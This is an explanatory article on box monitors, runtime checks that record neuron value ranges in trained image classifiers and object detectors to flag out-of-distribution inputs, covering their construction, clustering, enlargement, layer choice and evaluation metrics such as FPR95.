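# Box monitors for out-of-distribution detection in safety-critical neural networks

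## Out-of-distribution inputs and runtime monitors

A box monitor is a safety component that runs alongside a trained neural network and tracks the values of some of its neurons. Engineers first run the network on known data and record the lowest and highest value that each of these neurons reaches. During use, the monitor raises an alarm whenever an input drives one of them outside its recorded range. The first box monitors date from 2019. Researchers have since applied them to image classifiers, which put one label on a whole picture, and to object detectors, which find and label the separate objects in a scene. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) applies one to a detector for runways in images from a landing aircraft.

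Out-of-distribution (OoD) inputs are unlike the training data, while in-distribution (ID) inputs are of the kind the network learned to handle. A network trained to recognize cars, pedestrians and bicycles will eventually encounter something else, such as a sofa on the road. A runtime monitor runs beside a network and accepts or rejects each of its predictions. A box monitor does this to catch OoD inputs. What happens after a rejection depends on the surrounding system. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) says that the system in a self-driving car must warn the driver and hand over control.

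### Layers, neuron values and feature vectors

A neural network computes in stages, called layers. With three layers, the whole computation on an input x is

f(x) = f₃(f₂(f₁(x)))

The first layer takes the input, which for an image is a long list of pixel values, and turns it into a new list of numbers. Each later layer does the same with the previous layer's list, and the last layer produces the output. Each number in a layer's list is the value of one neuron for this input. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, a tutorial by Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), uses the simplest design, in which a neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through an activation function. A common activation function is ReLU, max(0, x), which keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. For example,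 if a ReLU neuron with weights 2 and −1 receives 3 and 5, its value is 1. If it receives 1 and 5, the sum is −3 and its value is 0.

Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. The layer a monitor reads is called its monitored layer. The feature vector is the list of all neuron values at that layer for one input, so a layer with 64 neurons gives a vector with 64 entries. For the second layer above, the feature vector is f₂(f₁(x)). In an object detector, a monitor can take a separate feature vector for each detected object, as Dario and colleagues do for each runway the detector marks.

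The last layer of a classifier has one neuron for each known class, and its raw values are the logits. A function called softmax turns the logits z₁, …, zₙ into probabilities:

probability of class i = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

The classifier assigns each class a positive probability, and the probabilities add up to one. It predicts the class with the largest probability. No class represents "none of these", so a classifier of cats and dogs given a picture of a frog still has to divide its probability between cat and dog. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the closed-world assumption behind most training, which is that future inputs will come from the same distribution as the training data.

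### New classes, changed conditions and ordinary errors

The frog belongs to a class the network never learned, which makes it the clearest kind of OoD input. Researchers call this semantic shift, or novelty. Any prediction the network can make for such an input is wrong, so a monitor should always reject it.

It is less clear how a monitor should treat a known class under changed conditions, such as a car in fog or a pedestrian seen through a different camera. Under this kind of change, called covariate shift, a correct answer still exists and the network may well give it. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened the test images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and measured a trained network's accuracy. It was 0.937 on the original images, then 0.804, 0.552 and 0.379 at brightness factors of 2,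 3 and 4. A monitor that rejected every image at factor 2 would reject about four correct answers for every wrong one, while a monitor that accepted every image at factor 4 would let through mostly wrong answers. These accuracies don't show a point at which the images become OoD. Whether a monitor should reject an image depends on whether the network still classifies that image correctly.

The network also misclassifies some ordinary ID inputs, which have no unusual lighting or strange objects. These make up about 6% of the original CIFAR-10 images. An OoD detector should accept them because they are ID, but a safety engineer would want them rejected because the predictions are wrong.

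Guérin and colleagues measured how much this matters by simulating a perfect OoD detector, one that rejects every OoD sample and accepts every ID sample. They tested it in 54 settings, 18 of them with new classes. In most of the new-class settings, the detector still missed more than 7% of all the network's errors. The exact figure depends on how many OoD images a test contains, because a perfect detector rejects every image of a new class and so misses only the errors on ID inputs.

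They therefore argue that a monitor should be judged by whether it rejects wrong predictions and accepts right ones, regardless of where the input came from. They call this standard out-of-model-scope detection, and *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) also adopts it. The choice of standard can change which monitor looks best. In the comparison by Guérin and colleagues, an early box monitor called Outside-the-Box caught the largest share of errors among six methods, but it did not stand out in the same way at separating OoD from ID samples. When the OoD images belong to new classes, both standards require the monitor to reject all of them, and they differ only on ID images that the network misclassifies.

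Even with new classes, it can be unclear whether an image is OoD. ImageNet-1k is a widely used collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and many tests use its validation set as ID data. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) re-examined images in that set that seemed as if they might belong to none of the classes. Of 474 that an initial pass had labelled as outside ImageNet, the re-examination certified 205 as OoD, found a valid ImageNet object in 197 and left 72 ambiguous. Of another 2,123 that the initial pass had marked "uncertain", 450 turned out to be OoD and 908 stayed ambiguous. The validation set therefore contains at least 655 OoD images, and tests will usually count a monitor's correct rejection of them as an error.

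### Why the network's own confidence is not enough

The monitor that needs the least computation uses the softmax output directly, accepting the prediction if the largest probability is high and rejecting it otherwise. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed this method, called maximum softmax probability, in 2017, and it remains the usual baseline.

Softmax confidence is weak because it depends only on the differences between logits. If three classes have logits 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Subtracting 10 from every logit leaves these probabilities unchanged, even though the support for every class has collapsed. Multiplying the original logits by 5 raises the top probability to 0.993.

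A ReLU network can become more confident as an input moves away from the training data. The network is piecewise linear, so its logits eventually change linearly along any fixed direction, and the gaps between them tend to keep growing. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) links this property to its test results on two-class problems, where all the fully connected ReLU networks gave extreme probabilities on OoD data. Bayesian models of a different design gave probabilities around 0.5, which is sensible when a model has no evidence for either class.

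Cheng and colleagues trained several networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and then showed them 10,000 pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST. The networks classified around 4,000 of the pictures as a digit with a probability between 0.95 and 1. Dividing all the logits by 3 before the softmax, which is called temperature scaling, spread the probabilities out enough that a cutoff of 0.6 filtered out a large part of the clothing and preserved performance on the digits. The demonstration used small networks and a single OoD set, and by 2023 it was already a standard illustration of an effect that Hendrycks and Gimpel had reported six years earlier. Cheng and colleagues themselves cite their reliance on Fashion-MNIST alone as an example of how not to collect test data.

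Newer networks' confidence matches their accuracy better when images are corrupted. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) compared three recent image classifiers (ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT) with three older ones on ImageNet and on 97 shifted versions of it, most of them with artificial corruptions. On ordinary images the recent models were underconfident, meaning their stated probabilities were below their accuracy. As the corruption got worse, the older models went from overconfident to extremely overconfident, while the recent ones moved towards a fair match or slight overconfidence. Correcting the confidence beforehand on clean data could make the match worse. Under severe corruption, every correction they tried left EVA worse matched than no correction. All these images still show known classes, so the results don't cover unknown objects, such as a sofa on the road.

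Classifiers can still be highly confident on images of classes they were not trained on. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Community-aware evaluation and threshold calibration for open-set plankton image recognition*, built classifiers on DINOv2, a large pretrained image model, and trained only the final layer to tell plankton species apart. The classifiers were right 96 to 98% of the time on known classes. On images of classes left out of training, they assigned a confidence of at least 0.90 to 28.0%, 50.4% and 38.5% of the images in the three datasets. In the first dataset, this happened more often with bubbles and fibres (57%) than with unseen organisms (24%), even though the organisms are more closely related to the known species.

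Still, confidence ranked known images above unknown ones better there than any other score tested, including distances computed from feature vectors, so using a network's internal features does not always work better than using its output.

Better features do not solve the problem either. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, trained classifiers on 50 aircraft variants and tested them on 50 others. Among the unseen aircraft to which the classifier gave a confidence of at least 0.9, they measured the share that a confidence threshold accepted. The share was 0.484 with ResNet50, an older network, and 0.869 with DINOv2, even though the DINOv2 threshold rejected nearly half of the known aircraft. ResNet50 is a poor baseline, since it correctly classified and accepted only a tenth of the known aircraft, compared with half for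 DINOv2. But their explanation does not depend on the comparison. They say that softmax measures which known class fits best, and one class can fit much better than the others without fitting well.

### Four ways to look for errors without the truth

Runtime checks are straightforward in most software. The program reads a state, such as the pressure in a tank, and compares it with a limit. A car's perception system is harder to check. It may miss an object, report one that does not exist, or get an object's class or size wrong. Detecting these errors directly would require a correct description of the scene, which is what the network is meant to provide. Other machine learning systems have the same problem. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 studies, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) observe that correct labels are often unavailable in operation, so monitors track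 substitutes such as drift in the incoming data.

Cheng and colleagues list four indirect routes for perception.

- **Redundancy.** A second source, such as another type of sensor, covers the same scene, and a disagreement counts as a sign of error.
- **Domain knowledge.** Some outputs cannot be right whatever the scene. An object whose reported motion violates Newton's laws is one example. Another monitor divides the image into regions, collects the positions and sizes of labelled objects in the training data, and raises an alarm when a detection matches none of them.
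- **Consistency over time.** Real objects do not vanish between two frames or turn from a pedestrian into a car. PerceMon, a tool from 2021, checks the stream of detections against rules in a formal logic of time and space, though it slows down rapidly as the number of objects in a frame grows.
- **Watching the network's internals.** The monitor reads the feature vector and compares it with those that known data produced.

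The first three routes work for any perception software, while the last, which box monitors use, is specific to neural networks. One advantage of checking the feature vector is speed, because it can detect a problem from a single frame, while a consistency check needs at least two. At 10 frames per second, a car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 1.4 metres between frames.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) reports that the European aviation safety agency EASA distinguishes monitoring of the input, the output and the "situation representation" in between. Input and output monitors are not designed to detect cases where an image looks valid and produces a confident output, but the internal features that the network normally relies on are absent. The paper describes a monitor for the representation itself as still missing. That seems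 too strong, since box monitors have monitored internal layers since 2019, although they record the ranges of neuron values without identifying what each neuron represents.

An alarm based on the network's internals is also ambiguous. Dario and colleagues point out that a strange feature vector may come from a strange input or from the network misreading a normal one, and the monitor cannot distinguish the two cases. They therefore classify box monitors as out-of-model-scope monitors, reserve the term OoD monitor for checks on the input data alone, and put checks on operating conditions, such as the aircraft's position, in a separate category. Most of the literature uses the term more loosely and calls box monitors OoD detectors. The ambiguity may not matter much for the car, since the prediction is suspect in both cases, but it matters a good deal to anyone investigating afterwards what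 went wrong.

### False alarms, misses and FPR95

A monitor raises a false alarm when it rejects a prediction that it should accept. This reduces availability, as when a car brakes for nothing or a landing aid switches itself off in good weather. A miss, where the monitor accepts a prediction on an OoD input, reduces safety. The table lists the possible outcomes and shows where the choice of standard changes the count.

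| Input and prediction | Monitor accepts | Monitor rejects |
|---|---|---|
| ID input, right prediction | correct | false alarm |
| ID input, wrong prediction | undetected error (correct by the OoD standard) | error caught (false alarm by the OoD standard) |
| Known class in changed conditions, right prediction | good answer kept (miss by the OoD standard) | false alarm (correct by the OoD standard) |
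| Known class in changed conditions, wrong prediction | miss | correct |
| New class | miss | correct |

Most monitors compute a score for each input and compare it with a threshold, so engineers can trade false alarms against misses by moving the threshold. To compare two monitors fairly, they have to fix one of these error rates. The most common metric, FPR95, is the share of OoD samples that a monitor accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID samples. Lower values are better. In a test with 2,000 ID and 2,000 OoD images, the monitor would accept 1,900 of the ID images and raise false alarms on the other 100. If it also accepted 600 of the OoD images, its FPR95 would be 30%. This figure is an average over OoD inputs that may differ greatly in difficulty.

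FPR stands for "false positive rate", but papers use "false positive" in different ways. In the convention that Yang and colleagues describe, the normal sample is the positive one, so a false positive is an OoD input that the monitor takes for normal (a miss). Guérin and colleagues use the term for a valid input that the monitor rejects (a false alarm). In object detection, it often refers to the detector's errors instead of the monitor's. Dario and colleagues follow that field's ordinary usage and apply the term to a box that the detector draws around something that matches no real object.

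The plankton study by Chen and colleagues reports a false positive rate at 95% of 0.31 for its first dataset, with the unknown classes as the positive ones. This means that a threshold strict enough to reject 95% of the unknown images also rejects 31% of the known plankton. The figure is easily mistaken for the usual FPR95, which is the share of unknown images accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of the known ones.

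## How a box monitor is built and how it decides

Two groups independently developed the box monitor in 2019. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) wanted to prove that a driving network developed by Audi could never give certain dangerous outputs. Their proof assumed that each neuron in a late layer stays within its range on the training data, so they needed a monitor to check that assumption on the road.

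Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019; conference version 2020) designed the monitor in *Outside the Box* to let a classifier output "do not know" when an input belongs to a class it was not trained on. They gave each class its own boxes, usually several. Most later box monitors for classifiers start from this design.

### From training data to boxes

The construction needs a trained network, a labelled dataset (normally the training set itself) and a choice of monitored layer. It leaves the network unchanged. For each class, the engineer goes through four steps:

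1. Run all the training inputs of that class through the network, and drop the ones it misclassifies.
2. Record the feature vector of each remaining input at the monitored layer.
3. Group the feature vectors into clusters, so that nearby vectors end up together.
4. Draw the smallest possible box, called a tight box, round each cluster.

Suppose the layer has d neurons and C is one cluster of feature vectors v = (v₁, …, v_d). The bounds of its tight box for neuron i are

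aᵢ = min { vᵢ : v in C }

bᵢ = max { vᵢ : v in C }

and the box is B(C) = [a₁, b₁] × … × [a_d, b_d]. A new feature vector v lies in the box if

aᵢ ≤ vᵢ ≤ bᵢ for every i from 1 to d.

A single neuron outside its range is enough to put the whole vector outside the box.

Dropping the misclassified inputs in step 1 is optional. Henzinger and colleagues say this choice is not crucial for detecting new classes, though their experiments suggested that the monitor misses less without these inputs. A picture of a 4 that the network classifies as a 9 probably has a feature vector close to those of real 9s, so including it would stretch a box for the 4s towards the 9s.

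Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021), in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, also build separate boxes from the misclassified inputs. Each class has one set of boxes for inputs that the network correctly assigned to that class and another for inputs that it wrongly assigned to that class. The monitor accepts a vector that lies only in the first set, answers "uncertain" if the vector lies in both, and rejects everything else. Many uncertain answers mean either that the boxes are too large or that the network does not separate right and wrong decisions at that layer. In tests on the MNIST digits, smaller clusters usually reduced the number of uncertain answers to zero. Wu and colleagues warn that the number can also fall to zero because the clusters have shrunk to single vectors, which is a bad result.

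### The decision at runtime

For a new input, the network predicts a class as usual, and the monitor reads the feature vector v during the same pass. The monitor then checks only the boxes of the predicted class. It accepts the prediction if at least one of these boxes contains v and rejects it otherwise.

The monitor checks only the boxes for the class that the network predicts. If an unknown symbol produces a feature vector inside a box for the digit 3, but the network classifies the symbol as an 8, the monitor rejects the prediction unless a box for the digit 8 also contains the vector.

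*Outside the Box* illustrates the procedure with a tiny network that has two inputs, two hidden neurons and two classes, here called A and B. Slides by Henzinger and colleagues give the weights. The hidden neurons compute

n₁ = max(0, −0.2x₁ + 0.8x₂)

n₂ = max(0, 0.3x₁ + 0.6x₂)

and the network then gives class A the score 1.1n₁ + 0.2n₂ and class B the score 0.1n₁ + 0.8n₂. It predicts the class with the higher score. The monitored layer is the hidden one, so the feature vector is (n₁, n₂). There are nine training inputs.

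| True class | Input | Feature vector | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.30, 0.45) | 0.420 | 0.390 |
| A | (0.5, 0.6) | (0.38, 0.51) | 0.520 | 0.446 |
| A | (0.4, 0.6) | (0.40, 0.48) | 0.536 | 0.424 |
| A | (0.2, 0.7) | (0.52, 0.48) | 0.668 | 0.436 |
| B | (0.7, 0.2) | (0.02, 0.33) | 0.088 | 0.266 |
| B | (0.6, 0.2) | (0.04, 0.30) | 0.104 | 0.244 |
| B | (0.7, 0.1) | (0, 0.27) | 0.054 | 0.216 |
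| B | (0.8, 0.1) | (0, 0.30) | 0.060 | 0.240 |
| B | (0.9, 0.2) | (0, 0.39) | 0.078 | 0.312 |

The network classifies all nine correctly, so all nine count. With one cluster per class, the tight boxes are

class A: [0.30, 0.52] × [0.45, 0.51]

class B: [0, 0.04] × [0.27, 0.39]

Suppose the next input is (0.3, 0.7). Its feature vector is (0.50, 0.51), and its scores are 0.652 and 0.458, so the network predicts class A. Both feature values are within the ranges for class A, so the monitor accepts the input. The second value lies exactly on the upper bound, which counts as inside, but a rounding error on a real computer could push it out. Wu and colleagues say that a working box monitor depends on precise computation, among other things.

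The network also predicts A for the input (0.2, 0.3), with scores of 0.268 and 0.212. But the input's feature vector is (0.20, 0.24), and both values are below anything the network produced for class A in training, so the monitor rejects the prediction.

### Why one box is too coarse

A box records the range of each neuron separately, so it loses all information about how the neurons vary together. Suppose a class has six training vectors in which the two neurons have equal values: (0, 0), (0.2, 0.2), (0.4, 0.4), (0.6, 0.6), (0.8, 0.8) and (1, 1). The tight box around them is the full square [0, 1] × [0, 1], which also contains (0.1, 0.9), a vector whose two values are far apart.

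Splitting the six vectors into a lower and an upper cluster gives two boxes, [0, 0.4] × [0, 0.4] and [0.6, 1] × [0.6, 1]. The vector (0.1, 0.9) is in neither box, because its first value fits only the lower one and its second value fits only the upper one. Together, the boxes cover 32% of the square.

Cheng and colleagues found this problem in practice on the Audi network, where minimum and maximum values alone were commonly not enough for a meaningful proof because the box could cover far more space than the data. One remedy is to use a shape that fits the data more closely than a box. *Outside the Box* instead uses a union of several boxes, which can follow a curved or broken-up cloud of vectors while keeping each membership test simple.

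A layer with many neurons can't be plotted to show how much empty space the clustering has removed. Wu and colleagues estimate it by dividing the single large box into a grid and counting the cells that the small boxes touch. In their example, five vectors in two dimensions have the tight box [0.1, 1.0] × [0.2, 1.0]. Two clusters reduce this to [0.1, 0.2] × [0.5, 1.0] and [0.6, 1.0] × [0.2, 0.3]. On a five-by-five grid, the first box touches four cells and the second touches three, so the estimated coverage is 7/25, or 28%. The exact share of the area is 12.5%. The grid estimate is higher because it counts a whole cell even when a box covers only part of it.

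### How many clusters to use

The clustering method in *Outside the Box* is k-means, which divides a set of vectors into k groups. It assigns each vector to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the mean of its group, and repeats until the groups settle. The user has to choose k beforehand. Henzinger and colleagues therefore start with one cluster and keep adding more for as long as each addition helps enough. They measure this by the sum of squared distances from the vectors to the centres of their clusters:

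Iₖ = Σⱼ Σ_{v in Cⱼ} ‖v − μⱼ‖²

Here μⱼ is the mean of cluster Cⱼ. The search stops at the first k for which

1 − Iₖ₊₁ / Iₖ < τ

where the engineer sets the threshold τ between 0 and 1. A small τ produces many small boxes, and a large τ produces a few big ones.

The diagonal shows how strongly τ can affect the boxes. If many vectors are spread evenly along it, k clusters cut it into k equal pieces, and Iₖ is proportional to 1/k². The search then stops at 6 clusters for τ = 0.3 and at 28 for τ = 0.07, and the boxes cover about 17% and 4% of the square, respectively. Real feature vectors vary in many directions at once, so an extra cluster usually brings a smaller improvement and the search ends sooner.

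Using more clusters reduces misses, because the boxes enclose less empty space. It also means more boxes to check and more false alarms, because each box is built from fewer training vectors. A box that covers many neurons needs a lot of data to keep false alarms low. Suppose a box encloses m training vectors and a new vector comes from the same distribution. For any one neuron, the new value has a 2/(m + 1) chance of being the highest or lowest of all m + 1 values, which would put it outside the box. If the layer has 84 neurons that vary independently, the chance that at least one leaves its range is about 15% for m = 1,000 and about 81% for m = 100. The true rates should be lower, because neurons in a real layer are not independent and many ReLU neurons stay at exactly zero.

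Wu and colleagues tested this trade-off on MNIST, with clothing pictures from Fashion-MNIST as the unknown inputs. They built 480 monitors, one for each combination of 12 values of τ, 10 digits and 4 layers. At the output layer, most monitors raised very few false alarms but missed many of the clothing pictures, so the boxes were generally too big. Lowering τ greatly reduced the misses. In most cases, the number of correctly accepted digits did not drop until τ fell below 0.1.

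The choice of τ hardly mattered for the digits 3, 5, 6 and 9, but it mattered a lot for others. Henzinger and colleagues had used one τ for all the classes of a dataset. Wu and colleagues found that choosing τ separately for each class always gave a better F1 score, which falls with both misses and false alarms.

K-means may not be the best method for this purpose, since it groups vectors by how close they are to a centre, not by how well they fit into a box. Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, compared it with methods that start from single vectors and repeatedly merge the two closest groups. The one they prefer, complete linkage, performed better than k-means in their tests. It measures the distance between two groups by their farthest pair of members, which discourages long, thin clusters, whose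 boxes contain a lot of empty space.

Yahiaoui and colleagues' monitor counts how many values lie outside the best-fitting box, while the original gives only a yes or no. More clusters improved its results on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes and a tenth as many images per class, they made it slightly worse at recognizing OoD images that resemble the known classes. Yahiaoui and colleagues attribute this to noise in the minimum and maximum values of small clusters. By default, they set the number of clusters to the square root of the number of training samples in the class, so a class with 5,000 samples gets 70 boxes.

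### Enlargement

Engineers can also reduce false alarms by widening the boxes after construction. The simplest way is a fixed buffer δ, which changes the range of each neuron to

[aᵢ − δ, bᵢ + δ]

The tutorial by Cheng and colleagues uses this form. In *Prioritizing Corners in OoD Detectors via Symbolic String Manipulation*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2022) allow a different buffer δᵢ for each neuron. Their definition of a box monitor also limits the widening by requiring each bound to lie within δᵢ of the neuron's value in at least one training vector.

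The other way is to stretch the box outwards from its centre by a factor. Write cᵢ = (aᵢ + bᵢ)/2 for the middle of neuron i's range and rᵢ = (bᵢ − aᵢ)/2 for half its width. Stretching the box by 10% changes the range to

[cᵢ − 1.1rᵢ, cᵢ + 1.1rᵢ]

Lukina, Schilling and Henzinger (2020), in *Into the Unknown*, turn this idea into a distance:

distance(v, B) = maxᵢ |vᵢ − cᵢ| / rᵢ

With c at the middle of the box, a distance of at most 1 means v lies in the original box, and a distance of at most 1.1 means it lies in the box stretched by 10%. Lukina and colleagues measure from the centre of the cluster, which can be slightly off the middle of the box. For a class with several boxes, the monitor uses the smallest distance. It can then report how far outside the boxes a vector lies, and the engineer can tune it by changing one threshold.

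In the two-neuron example, the box for class A has its middle at (0.41, 0.48) and half-widths of 0.11 and 0.03. The rejected vector (0.20, 0.24) is 1.9 half-widths from the middle on the first neuron and 8 on the second, so its distance is 8. The box would have to grow to eight times its size to accept the vector. A fixed buffer δ would have to be 0.21, several times the width of the second neuron's range.

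The two methods behave differently when neurons have different scales. A buffer of 0.1 is negligible for a neuron that ranges from 0 to 50, but it is more than twice the whole range of a neuron that goes from 0 to 0.04. A factor widens each range in proportion to its width, so it cannot widen the zero-width range of a neuron that had the same value throughout the cluster. The slightest change in that neuron then triggers an alarm. Wu and colleagues often saw zero-width ranges in the boxes of small clusters. A small buffer solves this problem.

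*Outside the Box* measures the effect of stretching on a network trained to recognize five of the ten MNIST digits, with the other five as unknown classes. A factor of 0.09 was enough to remove all the false alarms. (This must mean a stretch of 9%, since multiplying the box by 0.09 would shrink it.) Stretching further would only have let in more unknown digits. But the value comes from a plot of the same data it was meant to fit, so new images of the five known digits could still cause false alarms. To choose a factor for actual use, an engineer would need images of known classes that were not used to build or test the monitor.

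### Which layers to monitor

Henzinger and colleagues monitor layers close to the output, where they assume that inputs of the same class produce similar values and inputs of different classes produce different ones. Early layers respond more to raw appearance, so two photographs of the same kind of object, which can differ in almost every pixel, may have feature vectors that are far apart there.

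The last layers also have a weakness, because by then the network has dropped much of the information it does not need for its output. Cheng and colleagues found this in the Audi network when they trained small add-on classifiers to read properties of the scene from a late layer. For some properties, such as traffic in the adjacent lanes, the classifiers did hardly better than chance. A monitor at that layer would probably not detect anything unusual about the adjacent lanes either.

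No rule predicts which layer is best to monitor. Wu and colleagues got the best results at the output layer for MNIST, but for Fashion-MNIST the fourth layer from the end was better than the last three in most cases. They conclude that engineers have to test the candidate layers for each network.

One way to avoid choosing a single layer is to monitor several. In *Outside the Box*, each monitored layer has its own boxes, and the monitor accepts a prediction only if all the layers accept it. Adding a layer can therefore never cause a new miss, but it can cause new false alarms.

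The alternative is to join the feature vectors of all the layers into one long vector and build boxes for that. The two designs make identical decisions when each class has one box, but they differ when a class has several clusters. Suppose some images of a class fall into cluster 1 at both layers and the rest fall into cluster 2 at both layers. Separate monitors also accept an input that falls into cluster 1 at the first layer and cluster 2 at the second, a combination that never occurred in training. Boxes for the joined vector would normally exclude it. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that joining is more precise, but they decided against it because they consider the links between layers less important and because clustering works badly on very long vectors.

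One experiment on MNIST compared all seven combinations of the last three hidden layers. Monitoring more layers led to more alarms, and most of the additional alarms were correct. The last hidden layer alone worked well enough when the network had been trained on many of the digits, but when it had been trained on only a few, no single layer detected as much as the combination.

Yahiaoui and colleagues use the joined design and avoid the clustering problem by clustering on fewer features than the boxes cover. They also include convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position in the image. A box for each position would react whenever an object moved to the side, so the monitor records only three values for each filter: the lowest value, the highest value and the share of positions where the value is positive.

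They measured the effect of each added layer by AUROC, the probability that the monitor gives a randomly chosen OoD image a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen ID image. Random guessing would give 50%. In the table, "near" OoD images closely resemble the known classes, while "far" ones hardly resemble them at all. All the monitors include the penultimate layer, just before the output.

| Monitored layers | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-100, far | CIFAR-100, near |
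|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penultimate layer only | 92.5% | 90.0% | 83.5% | 79.6% |
| With the last convolutional layer | 92.9% | 90.3% | 84.7% | 77.7% |
| With the last two | 94.5% | 90.7% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| With the last three | 95.2% | 90.8% | 90.0% | 77.1% |
| With the last four | 95.5% | 90.7% | 89.9% | 76.2% |

Monitoring extra layers clearly improves detection of far OoD images, but it makes almost no difference for near OoD images on CIFAR-10 and somewhat worsens their detection on CIFAR-100. Yahiaoui and colleagues explain that near OoD images share colours, edges and textures with the known images, so the earlier layers add noise but little information. The best set of layers therefore depends on which unknown objects the engineer expects, which is a drawback because the monitor is meant to catch unexpected ones.

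### Tests on classes left out of training

Henzinger and colleagues tested their monitor by leaving some classes out of training. For a dataset with n classes, they trained one network on the first two classes, another on the first three, and so on up to n − 1. They built a monitor for each network and ran it on test images from all n classes. They used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs. For GTSRB, they report results with up to 20 known classes.

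| Dataset | Classes | Network's accuracy on known classes | Monitored layers | τ | Boxes stretched by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 99% | last four (283 neurons) | 0.07 | – |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 91–99% | last five (602 neurons) | 0.07 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 71–95% | last four (826 neurons) | 0.07 | – |
| GTSRB | 43 | 88–97% | last hidden layer (84 neurons) | 0.3 | 10% |

GTSRB needed looser settings because it has fewer than 1,000 training images per class. Tight boxes around small clusters would have rejected too many ordinary traffic signs. Engineers with little data for a class face the same choice between frequent false alarms and looser boxes that let more unknown objects through.

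The first method compared with the box monitor was a threshold on the softmax confidence, set at 0.9 and at 0.99. With two known classes, the top probability cannot fall below 0.5, so Henzinger and colleagues raised the threshold when there were few classes (0.9 became 0.95 for two). The method still did poorly with few known classes. A plot for Fashion-MNIST with three known classes shows the familiar overconfidence on images of an unknown class.

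A softmax threshold is a simple box monitor with one box per class at the output layer. Each box restricts its class's probability to [0.9, 1] and places no limits on the others. Henzinger and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason why combining the threshold with their monitor brought no clear improvement.

The second competitor was a Boolean abstraction, which records the on-off patterns of neurons instead of their ranges. It ran only on the smaller of the two network designs, the one used for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and covered one layer of 40 neurons. The box monitor covered 283 neurons on MNIST and 602 on Fashion-MNIST, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of using ranges instead of patterns.

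Each box monitor also had a second version, meant to imitate a monitor with enough data, whose boxes enclosed the test images of the known classes as well as the training images. This version necessarily raised no false alarms on those test images, because its boxes already contained them. But it often detected wrong predictions almost as well as the first version, even though its boxes were larger. This suggests that more training data would reduce false alarms without adding many misses, at least on these datasets.

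The results are hard to condense into a single detection rate. With two known classes out of ten, about 80% of the test images belong to new classes, and with nine known classes only about 10% do, so the test varies greatly within one series of networks. The paper also counts every rejected wrong prediction as a success, whether the image belongs to a new class or is an ordinary error on a known one. Wu and colleagues criticize counting the two together. This matters most for CIFAR-10, where the least accurate network misclassified 29% of the images of its known classes. A monitor that caught many of these errors would score well there even if it were mediocre at recognizing new classes.

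The unknown classes in these tests also come from the same collections as the known ones, with the same image size and style. The later comparison by Guérin and colleagues, which included this monitor, used a wider range of data. The known data were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), each paired with nine OoD sets. These sets included images from other collections and blurred, brightened or pixelated copies of the known images.

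## Other shapes for enclosing known activations

A box records the range of each neuron separately, so it accepts any combination of individually normal values. Clustering only partly fixes this. Other monitors enclose the known feature vectors in different shapes, which differ mainly in the dependencies between neurons that they preserve.

Suppose a class has five training vectors at a layer with two neurons:

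(1, 2), (2, 1), (3, 3), (4, 5), (5, 4)

The two neurons' values tend to rise and fall together. The tight box, [1, 5] × [1, 5], accepts (4.5, 1.5), although no training vector combines a high first value with a low second one. It also rejects (5.5, 5.5), which follows the trend in the data and lies only slightly beyond its range.

### On/off patterns

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka proposed a monitor in 2019 that ignores how large a neuron's value is and records only whether the neuron is on. The tutorial by Cheng and colleagues gives the encoding. For a threshold α, neuron i gets the bit

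sᵢ = 1 if vᵢ > α, and sᵢ = 0 otherwise

and the bits of all the neurons form a binary word. The monitor stores every word that the training data produce and rejects an input whose word is not among them. The natural threshold for a ReLU layer is α = 0, the point at which ReLU starts to suppress its input.

In the example, α = 0 is useless because all five training vectors give the word 11, and so does any other vector with two positive values. With α = 3, the median value of each neuron, the training words are 00 and 11. The monitor rejects (4.5, 1.5), whose word is 10, but accepts (50, 50), because a neuron that is far too active still counts as on.

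On/off patterns preserve dependencies among all the neurons. If any two of three neurons are sometimes on together but all three never are, the set of recorded patterns shows this, while checks on pairs of neurons cannot. However, the monitor loses all information about magnitude within the "on" and "off" states.

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka stored the words compactly in a binary decision diagram, a graph that tests one bit at a time and merges branches that continue in the same way. Looking up a word takes at most one test per neuron. The size of the graph depends on the order of the bits, and finding the best order is NP-complete, so engineers use heuristics. The method can run out of memory on large layers, as Henzinger and colleagues found when they built the patterns for a layer of 84 neurons.

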